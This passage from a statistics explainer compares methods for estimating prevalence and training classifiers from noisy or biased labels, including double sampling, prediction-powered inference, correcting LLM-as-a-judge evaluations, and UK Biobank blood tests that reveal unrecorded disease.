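The 100 checked people are a random sample of the population, so the fraction of positives among them estimates the prevalence, with a standard error of √(0.475 × 0.525/100) = 0.050. This is smaller than the 0.064 from corrected flip rates, even though the estimate doesn't use the biased set.

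The reason is that the flip rates describe each true class separately. Estimating them discards the number of positives in the clean sample, and the division by b − a then magnifies what error remains. A better method uses the reverse shares. In the example, 86.4% of recorded 1s and 23.2% of recorded 0s are positive, and the large set shows how common each recorded label is:

0.385 × 0.864 + 0.615 × 0.232 = 0.475

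This method, known as double sampling, does not divide by b − a, and the standard error is 0.039. Tenenbein introduced it in 1970. Swensen (1988), in *Estimating Change in a Proportion by Combining Measurements*, applied it to Norwegian labour statistics, where official registers give a fallible record for everyone and quarterly interviews give the accurate status of a sample.

Swensen expresses the precision through K, the squared correlation between the true and recorded labels. With n clean items and a very large biased set, the variances are

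- π(1 − π)/n for the clean sample alone
- π(1 − π)(1 − K)/n for double sampling
- π(1 − π)(1 − K)/(K·n) for corrected flip rates, which follows from the formula above.

Corrected flip rates are always less precise than double sampling. They are more precise than the clean sample alone only if K exceeds one half, which means a correlation above 0.71. Here K = 0.38, so the clean sample alone is at least as precise.

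Prediction-powered inference estimates the share of positives by taking the share of recorded 1s in the large set and subtracting the average difference between recorded and true labels in the clean sample. Suppose the 100 checked people include 45 recorded 1s, against 38.5% in the population, and 51 people whose true label is 1. The estimate is 0.385 − (0.45 − 0.51) = 0.445. This lowers the clean sample's 0.51 by the full 0.065 excess of recorded 1s, although a recorded 1 is only partial evidence of a positive. A tuned version, PPI++, multiplies the 0.065 by a factor that minimises the variance, here 0.63, and gives 0.47. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that for binary labels the tuned version is as precise in large samples as maximum likelihood, and that no other regular estimator does better without further assumptions.

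The table gives standard errors for 100 random checks and a very large biased set.

| Labels | Corrected flip rates | Clean sample alone | Prediction-powered inference | Double sampling or PPI++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four cells: a = 0.1, b = 0.7, π = 0.475 | 0.064 | 0.050 | 0.043 | 0.039 |
| Doctors' depression diagnoses: a = 0.187, b = 0.501, π = 0.219 | 0.133 | 0.041 | 0.050 | 0.039 |
| Accurate labels: a = 0.05, b = 0.95, π = 0.475 | 0.024 | 0.050 | 0.022 | 0.022 |

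For the doctors' diagnoses, the biased set adds almost nothing to 100 interviews. Corrected flip rates and untuned prediction-powered inference both do worse than using the interviews alone.

### Training the classifier

A classifier needs a probability for every kind of input, and the biased set helps much more with estimating these. A sample of 100 contains about 25 people from the third cell, whose true probability is 0.6. The table shows the standard error of the estimate of that probability when we know q exactly.

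| Use of the 100 checks | Standard error |
|---|---|
| Count the positives among the 25 people in the cell | 0.098 |
| Count a and b in the clean sample, then rescale q | 0.072 |
| Calculate a and b from the double-sampling shares, then rescale q | 0.046 |
| Fit a straight line from q to the true label | 0.042 |

With 40 cells instead of four, the first method would have two or three people per cell, while the other methods' errors would hardly change. The third method applies Bayes' rule to the shares 86.4% and 23.2% and lowers the standard error of b from 0.067 to 0.051 without extra checks.

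The last method is recalibration, which adjusts a trained model's outputs to match known labels. A line fitted to those labels reaches 0 at q = a and 1 at q = b, so it estimates the same flip rates indirectly. This method also uses the features of the checked items, but it doesn't need their recorded labels. A more flexible curve could also correct for a classifier that estimates q badly. But an increasing curve preserves the order of its inputs, so it can't repair a ranking that varying flip rates have distorted.

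Anyone measuring calibration with estimated flip rates has to allow for errors in those rates. A bound by Hanada and Futami includes the larger of the errors in a and b, divided by b − a. An error of 0.067, typical for b after 100 checks, could shift the measured calibration error by 11 percentage points.

Gold loss correction, which Hendrycks and colleagues proposed in 2018, was an early way to use a clean sample with neural networks. It trains a network on the biased labels and averages the network's predictions over the clean items of each true class. The final training uses these averages as the flip rates in forward correction and applies the ordinary loss to the clean items. Averaging predictions is convenient when the clean items have no recorded labels, but it gives the right rates only if the features determine the class. With q known exactly in the four cells, the averages are 0.28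 and 0.50 instead of 0.1 and 0.7. If the clean items do have recorded labels, counting those labels within each true class avoids this error.

### Correcting language-model judges

Developers now often use one language model to judge whether another model's answers are correct. The judge's verdict is a biased label, where b is the share of correct answers accepted and a is the share of wrong answers accepted. People check a few hundred answers, and the judge labels the rest.

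Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend correcting accuracy estimates for the judge's error rates. A judge that accepts 30% of wrong answers and 90% of correct ones (a = 0.3, b = 0.9) overstates any accuracy below 75% and understates any above it. If it accepts 70% of the answers, the corrected accuracy is 67%. By their variance formula, 200 human labels, split evenly between correct and wrong answers, would leave a 95% confidence interval at least about 16 points wide, however many answers the judge marks. They suggest first checking about ten answers of each kind, then using the results to divide the remaining checks.

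They accept the larger variance because flip rates can carry over to populations with a different prevalence. Suppose the clean sample for the four-cell population came from a clinic where 80% of people are positive but the flip rates are the same. Corrected rates would still give the right prevalence, 0.475. Prediction-powered inference would give 0.61, double sampling 0.72, and the clean sample alone 0.80. This advantage disappears if the checked items are a random draw from the population of interest.

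Chen and colleagues compared the methods in simulations with 2,000 items, of which 20, 100 or 200 had human labels. When the judge was right only 60% of the time in each class, the intervals from corrected rates were about ten times as wide as those from PPI++. With 20 human labels, the corrected rates were also noticeably biased.

They then used human votes between pairs of chatbots, with 414 to 494 votes per pair. A random tenth served as the clean sample, and two language models judged the rest. The 90% intervals for the win rate were 0.76 to 0.96 wide with corrected rates, 0.35 to 0.44 with prediction-powered inference, and 0.27 to 0.30 with the efficient methods. But the usual formula would give an interval roughly 0.23 to 0.26 wide from the 41 to 49 human votes alone. The judges' gaps between a and b were only 0.14 to 0.46, so their verdicts added little information.

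Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, tested how often corrected rates reduce the number of human labels needed. Eight models each judged the other seven on two sets of exam questions with known answers. Even with unlimited verdicts and the ideal mix of correct and wrong answers to check, corrected rates would have needed fewer human labels than simple counting in only 6 of 56 pairs on the text questions, and in none on the questions with images. Claude Sonnet 5's verdicts on GPT-5.5 were 84% accurate but would have required four times as many human labels as counting. GPT-5.5 answered about 81% of the questions correctly, so a judge that accepted every answer would have been almost as accurate. These results are evidence against corrected rates, but not against double sampling, which this comparison did not include.

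They also tested a way to allocate the human checks without a judge, by grouping answers by the model's stated confidence. With 200 checks of GPT-5.5's answers, taking equal numbers from each group gave a typical error of 4.6 percentage points, and taking numbers proportional to group size gave 2.5. A simple random sample would give about 2.8. Several models' confidence scores were badly calibrated, but this doesn't bias the estimate because the scores only define the groups.

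### Health records with a blood test for everyone

*The Label Is Not the Disease*, from November 2026, had true labels on a much larger scale. UK Biobank, a British research cohort, took blood from participants when they enrolled between 2006 and 2010, whether or not a doctor would have ordered a test. The study compared the results with the earlier health records of 186,449 participants. Among those with blood values in the range for diabetes, 19% had no record of the disease. The corresponding figures were 32% for kidney disease and 62% for anaemia.

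Because the tests did not depend on the records, the study could fit the propensity directly. It used a logistic regression on 115 features, such as age and recent contacts with a doctor, to predict which people with disease-range values had a record. Among people with diabetes-range blood sugar, split into ten groups by predicted propensity, the share with a record rose from 20% in the lowest group to 98% in the highest. Assuming a constant propensity of 81% would count each recorded case in the lowest group as 1.2 cases instead of five.

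Among participants with low haemoglobin, 57% of non-white participants had a record of anaemia, compared with 36% of white participants. Assuming a constant propensity would therefore exaggerate the ratio of non-white to white cases by a factor of about 1.6.

Some of this variation may be a consequence of the diagnosis, because doctors regularly test patients they have diagnosed. Among people with diabetes-range values, 99% of those who had taken a blood sugar test in the previous year already had a recorded diagnosis, compared with 39% of the others.

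The study then scored people without a record to choose whom a clinic should test. It treated anyone with a record or a disease-range value as positive, so a = 0. The score was Elkan and Noto's weight for unlabelled items, with a propensity that varies with the features. If the propensity were constant, this score would rank people in the same order as the probability of a record, and the correction would not change whom the clinic tests.

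The table shows how many people with disease-range values each logistic regression finds per 1,000 tests when the clinic tests the highest-scoring 10% of unrecorded people. "Direct" means the regression was trained on the blood results themselves.

| Condition | Recorded diagnoses | Corrected, all blood results | Direct, all blood results | Corrected, 10% of results | Direct, 10% of results |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
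| Diabetes | 15.6 | 18.2 | 20.5 | 16.4 | 16.8 |
| Kidney disease | 14.3 | 16.9 | 17.2 | 15.2 | 14.2 |
| Anaemia | 56.8 | 74.1 | 73.3 | 61.6 | 66.1 |

With a random tenth of the blood results, direct training did significantly better than the correction for anaemia, and the two methods didn't differ significantly for any other condition. That tenth still covered about 14,000 people, with roughly 375 unrecorded cases of anaemia but only about 50 of kidney disease. Kidney disease was the only condition where the correction did better, though not significantly. With a clean sample of a few hundred people, direct training would have had almost no cases to learn from.

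Clean labels also matter for evaluation. Among the more flexible models that the study trained on different labels, the one that best predicted later anaemia diagnoses was the worst at finding people who already had low haemoglobin. The blood test is also imperfect, because a single abnormal value may not last. Among people with anaemia-range values who still had no record of anaemia at a repeat assessment in 2012–2013, only 26% had values in that range at the repeat.

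### Choosing which labels to request

A learner can also choose which examples to check one at a time. *Active learning from positive and unlabeled examples* (Mansouri, Zilles and Ben-David, 2026) analyses this for PU data, where a request may go unanswered. If the example is positive, the expert confirms it with probability ω. The learner gets no answer for the remaining positives or for any negative.

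If the learner knows the class prior π, it starts with all classifiers in some family that label at most about a fraction π of the population positive. It requests labels only for items that the remaining classifiers label differently. When a request confirms that an item is positive, the learner eliminates every classifier that labels it negative. It eliminates none if the request returns no confirmation. The cap of about π keeps the learner from labelling everything positive.

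Ignoring smaller logarithmic factors, the number of requests needed for an error of ε is at most proportional to

D²·d·log(1/ε)/ω

where d is the VC dimension and D, the disagreement coefficient, measures how quickly the region of disagreement shrinks as the remaining classifiers become more alike. With randomly chosen requests, halving the error roughly doubles the number needed. With chosen ones, it adds a fixed number.

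Not knowing π adds a term proportional to D·d/(π²·ω), which does not depend on ε but is large for rare classes. The learner first estimates ω by requesting labels for anchor points, the items that all remaining classifiers label positive. It then narrows down π from how often the expert answers in the region of disagreement. If the expert rarely answers, positives must be scarce there, so the learner lowers its upper limit on π.

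The proofs assume that one classifier in the family makes no errors, so the features must determine the class. This assumption fails in the four-cell population, where every cell contains both classes. A confirmed positive there would wrongly rule out any classifier that predicts negative for its cell, even if that classifier is the best one.
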